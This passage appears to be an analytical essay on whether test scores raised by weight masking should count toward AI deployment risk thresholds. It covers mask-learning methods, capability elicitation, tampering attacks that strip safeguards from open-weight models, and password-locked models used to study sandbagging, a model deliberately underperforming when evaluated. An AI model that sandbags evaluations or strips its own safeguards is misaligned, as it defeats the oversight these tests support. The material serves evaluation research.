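# Whether capabilities elicited by weight masking should count toward deployment risk thresholds

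## Weight masking, capability elicitation and risk thresholds

Weight masking alters a trained neural network by switching off some of its weights and leaving the others unchanged. Engineers have long used it to make networks smaller, and more recently to adapt them to new tasks. It matters for AI safety because masking sometimes improves a language model's performance on a test, and some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers tie the results of such tests to risk thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold deployment.

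Suppose a model scores below a risk threshold on a capability test as shipped, but above it with a weight mask applied. Whoever uses the threshold must then decide whether the masked score counts. Few papers discuss both masking and thresholds, so much of the argument has to draw on related work about how evaluators elicit capabilities and what happens when people tamper with a model's internals.

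### What a mask does

A neural network repeatedly multiplies numbers that come from its input by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. Training sets the values of the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A weight mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask sets the weights paired with 0 to zero and leaves the others unchanged. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) writes the masked weights as θ ⊙ M, where θ is the list of weights, M is the mask, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

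Removing some of a model's weights can improve its performance if those weights suppress the right answer. Suppose a network's output is 3a − 4s, where a is an internal signal that favours the right answer and s is one that suppresses it, and the model answers correctly when the output is positive. When a and s are both 1, the output is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model gets the question wrong. The mask (1, 0) keeps the weight 3 and sets the weight −4 to zero, so the output becomes 3 and the model gets the question right.

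The same example shows a limit of masking. Only four masks are possible here, with outputs −1, 3, −4 and 0, and none gives more than 3 because masking cannot enlarge a weight or reverse its sign. If training had reduced the 3 to 0 instead of adding the −4, masking could not have recovered it. This limit may matter less in large networks. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ masks, and when n is in the billions, masking alone can produce a very wide range of behaviours. Removing weights might therefore create new abilities as well as remove or uncover existing ones.

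### How researchers learn a mask

Nobody can try 2ⁿ masks one at a time. A learned mask is a weight mask that comes out of optimising a task objective, and Zhang and colleagues obtain theirs like this:

1. Freeze every weight, and give each one a score of its own.
2. In each layer, keep the K% of weights with the highest scores and switch off the rest.
3. Run the model on training examples and compute the loss, a number that is large when the model's answers are bad.
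4. Nudge every score in the direction that should lower the loss, and go back to step 2.

The ordinary gradient can't guide the score adjustments in step 4. It measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each score, but such a change almost never alters which weights are selected, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The straight-through estimator gets around this problem. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) credits it to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass uses the real selection, with its zeros and ones. The backward pass, which works from the loss back to the scores, treats the selection step as the identity, as if each score multiplied its weight directly.

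Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give the rule that results. For a weight w with input x and score c, it is

c ← c − α · (∂L/∂y) · w · x

where L is the loss, y is the output that the weight feeds, and α is the step size. Try it on the two weights above, keeping one of the two. Let the loss be −y, so that a lower loss means a higher output and ∂L/∂y is −1. Start the scores at 0.5 for the weight 3 and 0.8 for the weight −4. The selection keeps the −4, and the output is −4, worse than the intact model. With α = 0.1, the score of the 3 rises to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the score of the −4 falls to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The selection now keeps the 3, and the output jumps to 3.

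The 3 was switched off when its score went up. It could come back because the rule updates a weight's score based on what the weight would contribute, even if the mask currently switches it off. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that a swap of this kind lowers the loss on the current batch, provided the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the mask does not change.

The guarantees are weaker in deep networks. Bengio and colleagues point out that the estimator is biased and that even the sign of the gradient may be wrong after backpropagation through several layers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares several ways of learning masks, reports that hard selection with an identity backward pass produced pathological rankings on one combination of model and task, where a smoother selection rule did better on average. A masked score therefore describes only the mask that one search found.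 A better search might find a mask with a higher score, and a failed search is weak evidence that no such mask exists.

Some versions of weight masking let the share of weights kept vary. In *Self-Masking Networks for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Taboada Warmerdam, Caron and Asano, 2024), a weight is active as long as its score stays above a cut-off, so the number of active weights can change during the search. For one of the paper's image models, the mask takes up 86 megabits, compared with 2,752 for a full fine-tuned copy, as expected when a single bit replaces a 32-bit number. Anyone who already has a model's weights could therefore get a mask as a small download.

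Although a mask is small compared with the model, a mask for a model with eight billion weights still has eight billion entries, or about a gigabyte, and the search sets them using examples of the task. Zhang and colleagues use the same examples and objective as for ordinary fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights themselves), and *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the method to models that handle images as well as text. Learning a mask is in this sense a form of training, so some of what the masked model can do may come from the examples.

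In an early study, *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared masking with fine-tuning on BERT, a 2018 language model with about 109 million weights. On each of eleven tasks, from tagging parts of speech to choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, the masked model scored within 0.7 points of the fine-tuned one. The match was less close for a related model, RoBERTa, which scored nine points lower with masking on the task with the least training data. Both models are small by present standards, and the tasks came with thousands of labelled examples. The experiment is good evidence that masking can adapt a model about as well as fine-tuning can, but much weaker evidence that BERT already had the abilities. BERT needs an extra output layer for each new task, and Zhao and colleagues filled that layer with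 random numbers and then masked it too, so part of the adaptation came from selecting useful weights among random ones.

### Pruning rules, attention heads and other near relations

Masks can also be computed without a search. The best-known way to do this for language models is Wanda, a pruning rule introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It runs the model once over a sample of text (128 passages in the paper's experiments) and measures the typical size of the signal arriving at each weight. It then multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its incoming signal and, for each output separately, switches off the weights with the lowest products. The remaining weights keep their values, and there is no retraining.

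In the two-weight example, with both signals at 1, the products are 3 and 4, so WandA removes the 3 first. The output drops from −1 to −4, whereas someone looking for a hidden ability would want it to rise. WandA is designed to disturb the output as little as possible, and removing the −4 would have moved the output by 4 rather than 3. If the signal s were usually faint, say 0.1, the second product would fall to 0.4 and WandA would remove the suppressing weight instead. A fixed rule can therefore raise a test score only as a by-product, whereas a learned mask is optimised to raise it. Because WandA doesn't optimise for right answers, a high score after using it gives less reason to suspect that the masking taught the model the subject.

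Wanda produces a weight mask in the strict sense, but the mask is not learned. SparseGPT, which Sun and colleagues use as a baseline, is not weight masking in that sense because it also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

Masking whole attention heads is a less clear-cut case of weight masking. Attention heads are parallel units in a language model that each gather information from other positions in the text. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplies each head's output by a variable that is either 1 or 0. Every head has its own output matrix, so setting its variable to 0 has the same effect as zeroing every weight in that matrix, which makes this a coarse form of weight masking. Removing each of the 96 heads in one part of a translation model individually made a statistically significant difference to the translation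 score in eight cases, and the score rose in four of those. Head masks can also be learned. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives each head a score, keeps a fixed number of heads, and trains the scores with the straight-through estimator.

By contrast, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They set the outputs of chosen attention heads to zero only at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) and leave the heads working as usual at every other position. A weight mask cannot do this because it switches a weight off for the whole text, so their results bear on weight masks only by analogy.

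Model tampering means any change to a model's weights or internal activations, including masking and fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) includes WandA among the six tampering attacks it tests. It is one of the few studies to use a weight mask to elicit capabilities for evaluation.

### Why evaluators go looking for hidden ability

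Elicitation is any effort to bring out the best performance a model can give on a task. Testers need it because a model that does something dangerous in a test has shown that it can, whereas a model that fails may have been given a clumsy prompt or lacked a tool that a real user would supply. Che and colleagues argue that the worst behaviour testers find by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, since they cannot try every input. There are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, accordingly holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, goes further and treats any capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about a testing configuration.

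The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The techniques it lists are careful prompts, external tools, choosing the best of several answers, and software that lets the model work in steps or in teams. None of these changes the weights, so masking extends ordinary elicitation practice, and accepting the case for better prompts does not commit someone to accepting the case for masking.

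Under-elicitation produces a score below what the relevant actor could obtain from the model. Over-elicitation produces a score above what that actor could obtain, or one that the elicitation method itself created. Most writing on the subject focuses on under-elicitation. That seems right for prompts, since a user could type any prompt that gets a correct answer, but with masks over-elicitation is also a real possibility.

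Evaluators also have reason to look inside a model because developers often suppress abilities on purpose. The most common method is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore measures knowledge and resistance to misuse separately. It warns that measuring knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model can hold hazardous facts and still refuse to give them out.

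Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Che and colleagues applied one such method to a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach. In the toy example, the knowledge is gone if the 3 has shrunk to 0, and hard to reach if the 3 remains but now has a −4 beside it. The unmasked model may score equally badly in both cases, but a mask can help only in the second, by removing the −4.

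A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test of an ability it has. Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish this from refusal because it is strategic, in that the model does worse under evaluation than it would elsewhere. Because natural cases are hard to study, researchers build password-locked models, which are trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The researcher knows that the ability is there and can check whether a given method brings it out without the password. This gives evaluators something close to a known answer against which to validate masking.

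### Who could apply a mask

Applying a mask requires access to the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and change its weights as the evaluator did. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand tampering, notes that such changes remove safeguards with modest computing power, and that the leading open-weight models trail the closed ones by only several months. In an API-only deployment, customers send inputs and receive outputs but never hold the weights, so they cannot apply a mask. The developer's staff still can, and so could anyone who stole the weights. For this reason, Che and colleagues group leaked models with open ones. They also include services that let customers fine-tune models, although such a service need not let customers apply a mask.

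### The positions in dispute

There are three possible answers to whether a masked score should count towards a risk threshold. Hardly anyone has defended them for masks in particular, so this section reconstructs them from work on tampering and elicitation.

One answer is to always count the masked score, however the developer deploys the model. The best support for this is an analogy that Che and colleagues draw with safety engineering, where a building must bear several times its expected load. On this view, a mask is an overload test. Weights can leak, and an undiscovered prompt might elicit the same capability as the mask. Che and colleagues propose tampering with both closed and open models to learn about unforeseen prompts. But an overload test needs a known relation between the test load and the real one. If a mask can produce scores that no user could obtain, counting them all would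 trigger safeguards, or hold back a useful model, because of a risk that may not exist.

A more permissive answer is to count the score only where someone could apply the mask. This fits the practice of the AI Security Institute, which uses elicitation experiments to assess a model's abilities in relation to the skills, knowledge and resources of different malicious actors. Under this rule, the score counts for released weights, but the developer of a well-guarded API can set it aside. The difficulty is deciding who could apply the mask. That depends on the chances of theft, insider access and later release of the weights, and an evaluator would want to check the developer's confidence about those. It also depends on skill, because learning a mask for a dangerous task takes examples of that task, which not every attacker has.

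The remaining option is to treat the masked score as a diagnostic that never counts by itself. A high score would require the evaluator to investigate further, for instance with better prompts or fine-tuning, and only capabilities found that way would count toward the threshold. The argument for this is that a masked score might reflect the search for the mask more than the model. Ramanujan and colleagues found masks that turn networks of random, untrained weights into working image classifiers, and few people would say those networks could already classify images. This concern is serious if the threshold is about what the model contains, but much weaker if it is about what people can do with the model. Once the weights are public and the masked model reliably answers new questions about a dangerous subject, an attacker who has the mask can do the same harm whether the mask revealed the ability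 or created it.

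## Which capability a risk threshold refers to

Some thresholds concern what a model contains and others what people can do with it, so decision-makers have to check which kind a rule uses. Four sets of rules matter most for the strongest models in December 2026. One is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose Safety and Security chapter guides developers in complying with the EU's AI Act. The other three are company policies: version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but no replacement seems to have appeared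 by early December. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets its legal duties in Europe and California.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers who publish such policies generally intend to test without underestimating a model's capabilities. That intention favours trying hard to elicit capabilities, but it leaves open whether masking is a fair way to do so.

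### Which copy of the model to test

The EU Code is the most specific here. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires developers to give evaluators adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Its example is a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's activations and gradients. Learning a mask requires gradients and the ability to run the model with some weights switched off, but the Code doesn't list the latter.

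This suggests that running the same test on the helpful-only version is an easy first check for anyone who has a masked model's score. If the helpful-only version scores as high, the mask probably did little more than switch off refusals. The masked score is then irrelevant, because the Code already directs evaluators to use a version without refusals. The hard cases are those where the masked model also outscores the helpful-only version.

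Google takes a similar approach without prescribing a particular version. It defines its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Its glossary also treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come "primarily" from the same original training run. A masked copy gets all its remaining weights from that run, so on a literal reading it is the same model. But Google wrote the definition with successive versions of its own models in mind, and it doesn't fit an evaluator's altered copy well. The word "primarily" also leaves room to argue that the mask itself contributed most of the ability.

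OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities during development and before deployment. Its threshold definitions describe what a model can do or help someone do, and two of them include models with tools attached. Anthropic's thresholds also describe what "AI systems" can do, but Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed one. Under its policy, whether a masked copy's capabilities count toward a threshold is a matter of judgement.

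### How hard to try, and whose efforts to match

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Examples include extra computing power when the model runs, looser rate limits, software scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and the setting in which people will use the model, such as the tools it will have.

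Both are minimum requirements. An evaluator who learns a mask that no realistic attacker could learn exceeds the Code's second requirement without violating it. A developer who never tries masking could defend this by arguing that the relevant attackers have no access to the weights. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods might one day weaken that defense, if evaluators come to regard masking as one of them. For now, masking has too short a record as an evaluation method for that argument to be very persuasive.

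Appendix 3 of the Code doesn't mention over-elicitation and warns only about scores that are too low. It does, however, require internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In ordinary scientific use, a test has internal validity if the result has the cause that the tester thinks it has, and external validity if the result carries over to other settings. If the evaluator fitted a mask to the test's own questions, the test would lack internal validity. If nobody outside the laboratory could obtain the score, it might lack external validity. A developer contesting a masked score would find better support in these requirements than in the appendix's provisions on elicitation.

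Google tests models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems people will probably build with them. "Other augmentations" is broad enough to include a mask, but the stated purpose suggests that only masks somebody is likely to use would count. Google also recognises that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its evaluators do, so it concludes that evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does.

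Risk thresholds often specify an actor. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for people with low to medium resources. Anthropic's lower threshold in this area concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and its higher one concerns well-resourced teams, such as those with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Someone with a basic technical background is unlikely to learn a mask for a weapons task they don't understand, though they might download one somebody else made. A team of specialists could plausibly learn its own. The same masked score may therefore be more relevant to the higher threshold than to the lower one.

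The AI Security Institute's protocol also accounts for differences between actors. It is a checklist for running experiments and sets no thresholds, but several of its items apply directly to masks, including a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test material leaking into the training data. Researchers at the institute report negative results as well as positive ones, which for masking would mean reporting failed searches.

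The baseline needs care because a masked score that beats a badly prompted model may show only that the prompts were bad. Even large developers have skipped simple methods. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or getting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk of serious under-elicitation to be low.

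### Whether any rule mentions masking

Appendix 3 of the Code mentions fine-tuning twice, as an elicitation method and as an attack that safeguards should withstand, but doesn't mention masking or pruning. Google's framework doesn't mention them either, although it warns that people may be able to remove any safeguard, and so access critical capabilities, if weights are released or modified without permission. Anthropic's recommendations for its higher thresholds refer to "stolen or modified model weights", but the sections of its policy on thresholds and risk reports set no standard for elicitation. OpenAI's threshold definitions mention tools but not changes to weights, and its governance framework refers to progress in elicitation techniques without listing any.

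Anyone who wants to count a masked score must therefore argue by analogy, and the best analogy is with fine-tuning, which the Code accepts. Both methods change the weights, and a learned mask is trained on the same kind of examples. The Code's list is illustrative, since it uses the words "such as", and one of its recitals calls for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing and reducing risk. The Code also doesn't require proof that an ability was in the model before fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning can teach a model new things. This suggests that the drafters cared about what a relevant actor could get out of a model, not only what it already contained.

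That reading supports counting some masked scores and excluding others, but it gives little help to a decision-maker who can't name an actor with the access and skill to use the mask.

Under the Code, a masked score could also be useful without counting toward a risk threshold. Throughout a model's life, developers must run lighter tests that need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, and must look more closely if the results justify it. A surprising masked score could similarly lead to a full evaluation. This is close to the view of masking as a diagnostic, though the Code does not give masking this role either.

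### Crossing a threshold and judging the remaining risk

A capability threshold determines when a developer needs safeguards, and the developer judges separately whether the model is safe enough to deploy with them. Google first assesses "inherent risk", the risk without mitigations. If the model reaches no threshold, Google considers the risk acceptable. If it reaches a critical level for misuse, Google develops safeguards and then assesses the "residual risk", considering how easily someone could get around the safeguards, how widely Google will deploy the model and what other public models can already do. A safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, must support the decision.

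Anthropic's risk reports also analyse the risk that remains after mitigations. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at its High capability level. A model at its Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

There is good reason to count a masked score at the first stage and let the developer rely on its security at the second. The common objection that no customer could apply the mask is about access, which is one of the things the second stage covers. A developer who uses that objection at the first stage, to keep the model below the threshold, may never have to show that thieves and insiders can't get at the weights. Under Google's procedure, for instance, a model that reaches no threshold needs no safety case.

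The two stages overlap somewhat, however. The Code ties elicitation to the abilities of relevant attackers, and several thresholds specify whom a model might help, so some facts about access and skill already matter at the first stage. Counting a score that no one could obtain can also cost the developer money, because crossing a threshold brings expenses even when the developer goes on to deploy the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

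OpenAI's handling of its model Astra illustrates the two stages. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused some of its work. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This finding describes what Astra could do under favourable conditions, not what an ordinary customer would get from it. OpenAI then planned to release the model with stronger safeguards. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described how it judged at each stage whether its protections were sufficient for a model's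 capabilities and access.

Astra crossed the threshold without weight masking, so the case sets no precedent for capabilities elicited by tampering. But it shows that OpenAI can designate a model as Critical and still release it, so counting a masked score toward a threshold would not by itself rule out deployment.

### Thresholds that go beyond observed behaviour

A risk threshold need not depend on how the shipped model has behaved, so the fact that the model has never behaved that way as shipped doesn't rule out counting a masked score. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly accounting for much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies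 effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the relevant capability was one that no deployed model had yet shown.

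This answers the general objection but gives little support for counting capabilities elicited by masks. Anthropic's rule refers explicitly to expectations, and the company's evidence concerned its pace of development, not an altered copy of a model. Other rules are stricter. Google's first threshold for AI research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially, so a test score alone could not meet it, whether or not the model was masked.

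OpenAI's practice lies in between. As a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A masked score carries more weight under such a rule, because it only has to undermine the developer's case that the model has not crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

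### What a masked score bounds

People often describe the result of tampering with a model as an "upper bound" on its abilities. To see what this could mean, let S be a set of changes that someone is allowed to make, such as all possible prompts, all possible masks or every fine-tuning run below a certain cost. Let C(S) be the best test score that any change in S can produce. An evaluator tries some of these changes and gets a best score of m. Then

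m ≤ C(S)

because the evaluator may have missed a better change. Any score that comes out of a search is thus a lower bound on C(S). OpenAI applies the same reasoning to elicitation in general and treats the result of a single effort as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

Suppose the threshold is 60%, and a model scores 40% with the best prompt found and 65% with the best mask found. Then C(prompts) is at least 40% and C(masks) is at least 65%. C(prompts) could still be below the threshold, at 45%, or above it, at 80%, because neither set of changes includes the other.

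The two-weight network with output 3a − 4s illustrates the same point. With both signals at 1, the best mask raised the output from −1 to 3. A prompt that raised a to 2 and reduced s to 0 would give 6 without a mask. If no prompt could change either signal, the output would stay at −1 without a mask. The evaluator can find out which case applies only by experimenting on the actual model.

Someone free to set every weight to any value could copy the effect of any mask, so C(masks) can't exceed C(all weight changes). But a real fine-tuning run has limited data and computing power, and may never reach the weights that a mask search finds. Whether masking beats fine-tuning with the same data and computing power is also an empirical question.

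For a masked score to be an upper bound on what customers could get through prompts, it would have to satisfy

C(prompts) ≤ m

This claim is much stronger than the first inequality, and it can fail even when masks are more powerful than prompts. If C(prompts) is 70% and C(masks) is 80%, but the search stops at a mask that scores 65%, a customer with the right prompt would exceed the supposed upper bound by five percentage points.

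Che and colleagues found that the success of tampering attacks could give "conservative estimates" of how well attacks that worked only through the model's inputs would succeed. This is a pattern across the models they tested, so it supports a prediction about similar models, but that prediction could be wrong. Le and colleagues, in an August 2026 paper on models that hide an ability, refer instead to upper-bound estimates from tampering. No search can guarantee an upper bound. If the term means an estimate that usually errs on the high side, it needs the same evidence as Che and colleagues' claim, which is a record of how often other methods score higher than tampering on comparable models. "Conservative estimate" is the better term because it doesn't suggest a guarantee.

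OpenAI uses "upper bound" in another way. If a model sandbags and better elicitation doesn't solve the problem, the *Preparedness Framework* suggests a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored had it tried. The evaluator picks a high figure to allow for what the tests may have missed. A masked score could be the starting point, but the evaluator would have to add a margin to it, and the mask search doesn't determine how large that margin should be.

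Even the lower bound needs care, because tests are noisy. Suppose 100 masks each give a model a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 100 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 masks will score about 62% on average, and an evaluator with a threshold of 60% would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed it. On new questions, the same mask would score about 50%. A learned mask comes from a long search, so the relevant score is on questions that were not used to find or choose it.

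Even a valid test score may not show that a model has the ability the threshold describes. OpenAI's routine tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI warns that passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached the threshold. For example, many people who can pass a multiple-choice biology test couldn't help build a weapon, although someone who can't pass it probably couldn't either. Masking can raise a model's score on such a test without showing that the model has the dangerous ability. Before concluding that a model has crossed the threshold, an evaluator would want to see the masked model succeed at tasks closer to the real one, such as finding faults in a laboratory procedure.

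## Whether a mask reveals an ability or creates one

Searching for a learned mask is a form of training, so it might give the model an ability it lacked. This is the main reason to suspect that a masked score reflects over-elicitation.

Masks can create abilities, at least in small networks. It is harder to tell whether a given mask created an ability in a given language model, and the masked model's score alone is not enough to determine this.

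### Masks on untrained networks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to networks whose weights were still random. Such a network identifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, the same as guessing, and a random mask doesn't change that. The researchers then trained a copy of the network and kept only the weights in the untrained original whose counterparts in the copy had ended up large. The original's accuracy rose to nearly 40%. Its remaining weights hadn't changed, so the entire gain came from the mask.

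When the researchers favoured weights that had also kept their sign during training, accuracy rose to about 80%. A learned mask reached 95.3%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training of the same network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network reached 65.4% with a learned mask and 75.4% with ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues call masks that lift an untrained network above chance "supermasks".

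They also suggest that applying the mask partly substitutes for training, because a rule that keeps the large weights mostly removes weights that training was already pushing towards zero. In related pruning experiments, they froze some weights at zero and others at their starting values, then retrained the rest. Zeroing only the weights that had shrunk during training worked better than zeroing every pruned weight, which fits this explanation.

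Ramanujan and colleagues showed that the effect extends beyond toy problems. On ImageNet, where a network must sort photographs into a thousand categories, their masked random network got 73.3% right. ResNet-34, a smaller network with ordinary training, scored the same, and ordinary training of the masked network's own architecture gave 78.1%. The 73.3% result used random weights that all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the masked network reached 68%. Because the weights were random in both cases, the network's ability to classify photographs came from the labelled examples used to choose the mask.

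### Why masks can build almost anything in principle

Masking can't enlarge a single weight or reverse its sign, but that limit mostly disappears when many weights act in parallel. Suppose a task needs a weight of 0.7, and a random network has four parallel paths with weights 0.81, −0.47, 0.33 and −0.12. The closest single path is off by 0.11. If the mask keeps the first and last paths, their weights add to 0.69, off by only 0.01. With n paths there are 2ⁿ possible sums, so a modest number of random weights can approximate almost any weight in the range.

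Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned the idea that random networks contain good subnetworks into a theorem. Take any target network F with l layers that meets these conditions:

- F is fully connected and uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- No layer's weight matrix lengthens its input, and no single weight exceeds 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to that layer.
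- The inputs to F have length at most 1.

If a random network with 2l layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it has a mask that brings its output within ε of F's output on every allowed input. The required width grows polynomially with the size of F and with 1/ε.

The original bound required enormous networks. Its proof looked for one suitable path at a time, while *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) used sums of several random weights, as in the example above. For a target 1,000 units wide and ten layers deep, this cuts the extra width from a factor of about 100 trillion to about nine, ignoring constants and the dependence on accuracy.

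The theorem removes one possible defense of a masked score, that a mask can't add anything because it only deletes things. A large model has room for small specialist networks that nobody put there. But the theorem isn't a statement about language models, because their weights aren't independent random numbers, they contain attention layers, and the proofs need a target smaller than the network that hosts it.

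Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best mask for every kind of data, though good masks are still found in practice. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, treat the existence of good masks as settled and work on how to find them. Ramanujan and colleagues' method requires choosing in advance what share of each layer to keep, and even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows over 18 million combinations of these shares. *Double-Scoring* adds dummy scores that belong to no weight. Real and dummy scores compete for a fixed number of places, so the number of real weights kept in each layer adjusts automatically.

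On pictures of clothing in ten categories, the new method took an untrained network to 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for the older method and about 9% for random masks. The comparison slightly favors the new method because its mask removed 81% of the weights, while the older one removed 90%. When both removed 90%, the scores were 78.0% and 77.7%. The advance is mostly that the search needs less tuning, which makes it easier to uncover a hidden ability but also easier to build one by accident.

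Coarse masks are less likely to create an ability. Malach and colleagues also studied masks that remove whole neurons from two-layer random networks, and found that these are no more powerful than training the last layer alone. Networks masked this way can't efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron. Masks over attention heads are similarly coarse, but nobody seems to have proved a matching result for them.

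### Masks on fine-tuned language models

The closest evidence on modern language models comes from Mask Fine-Tuning. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned every weight of a model until its test score stopped improving. They then froze the best version and used the same training examples to learn a mask that switched off 10% of the weights in one group of four layers. The learned masks raised all 24 scores across four models and six tests.

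The gains varied a lot in size. LLaMA3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, rose from 59.6 to 65.6 on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. That is about 32 more successes on 541 prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model rose only from 76.8 to 77.3, or about seven more correct answers out of 1,320. This 0.5-point gain is less than half the standard error of 1.2 points that comes from having a limited number of problems.

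Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons. Random masks of the same size lowered every score, to 58.8 and 74.9 for this model, so it matters which weights are masked. More rounds of ordinary fine-tuning also lowered this model's scores, to 57.5 and 74.4, so the gains don't come from just any extra training.

The gains may still come from training the mask. On the instruction data, the mask cut the training loss of an older model, LLaMA2-7B, from 0.125 to 0.060, so the masked model fitted its examples much more closely. Each model had already been trained on those examples, which makes it unlikely that the mask added new facts, but another pass in a new form can still teach a model something. The results fit both the view that some weights were getting in the way and the view that training the mask taught the models something more. Telling these apart would have required a model that lacked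 the ability, which the researchers had no reason to include because they were trying to improve models, not find out what was in them.

The instruction mask that raised LLaMA3.1-8B's IF-Eval score by six points also lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 50.0 to 44.5. Zhang and colleagues expect this from a specialised mask. It matters to evaluators because a dangerous project needs several abilities at once, and a mask that raises the score on one test may weaken other abilities. A mask learned over all the layers of LLaMA3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 2.9 points, although the same approach helped LLaMA2-7B.

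### How much a mask can store

Some masks are too small to hold much knowledge, and this can be calculated. If a mask switches off a fraction p of N weights, the number of bits needed to specify it is about

N · H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

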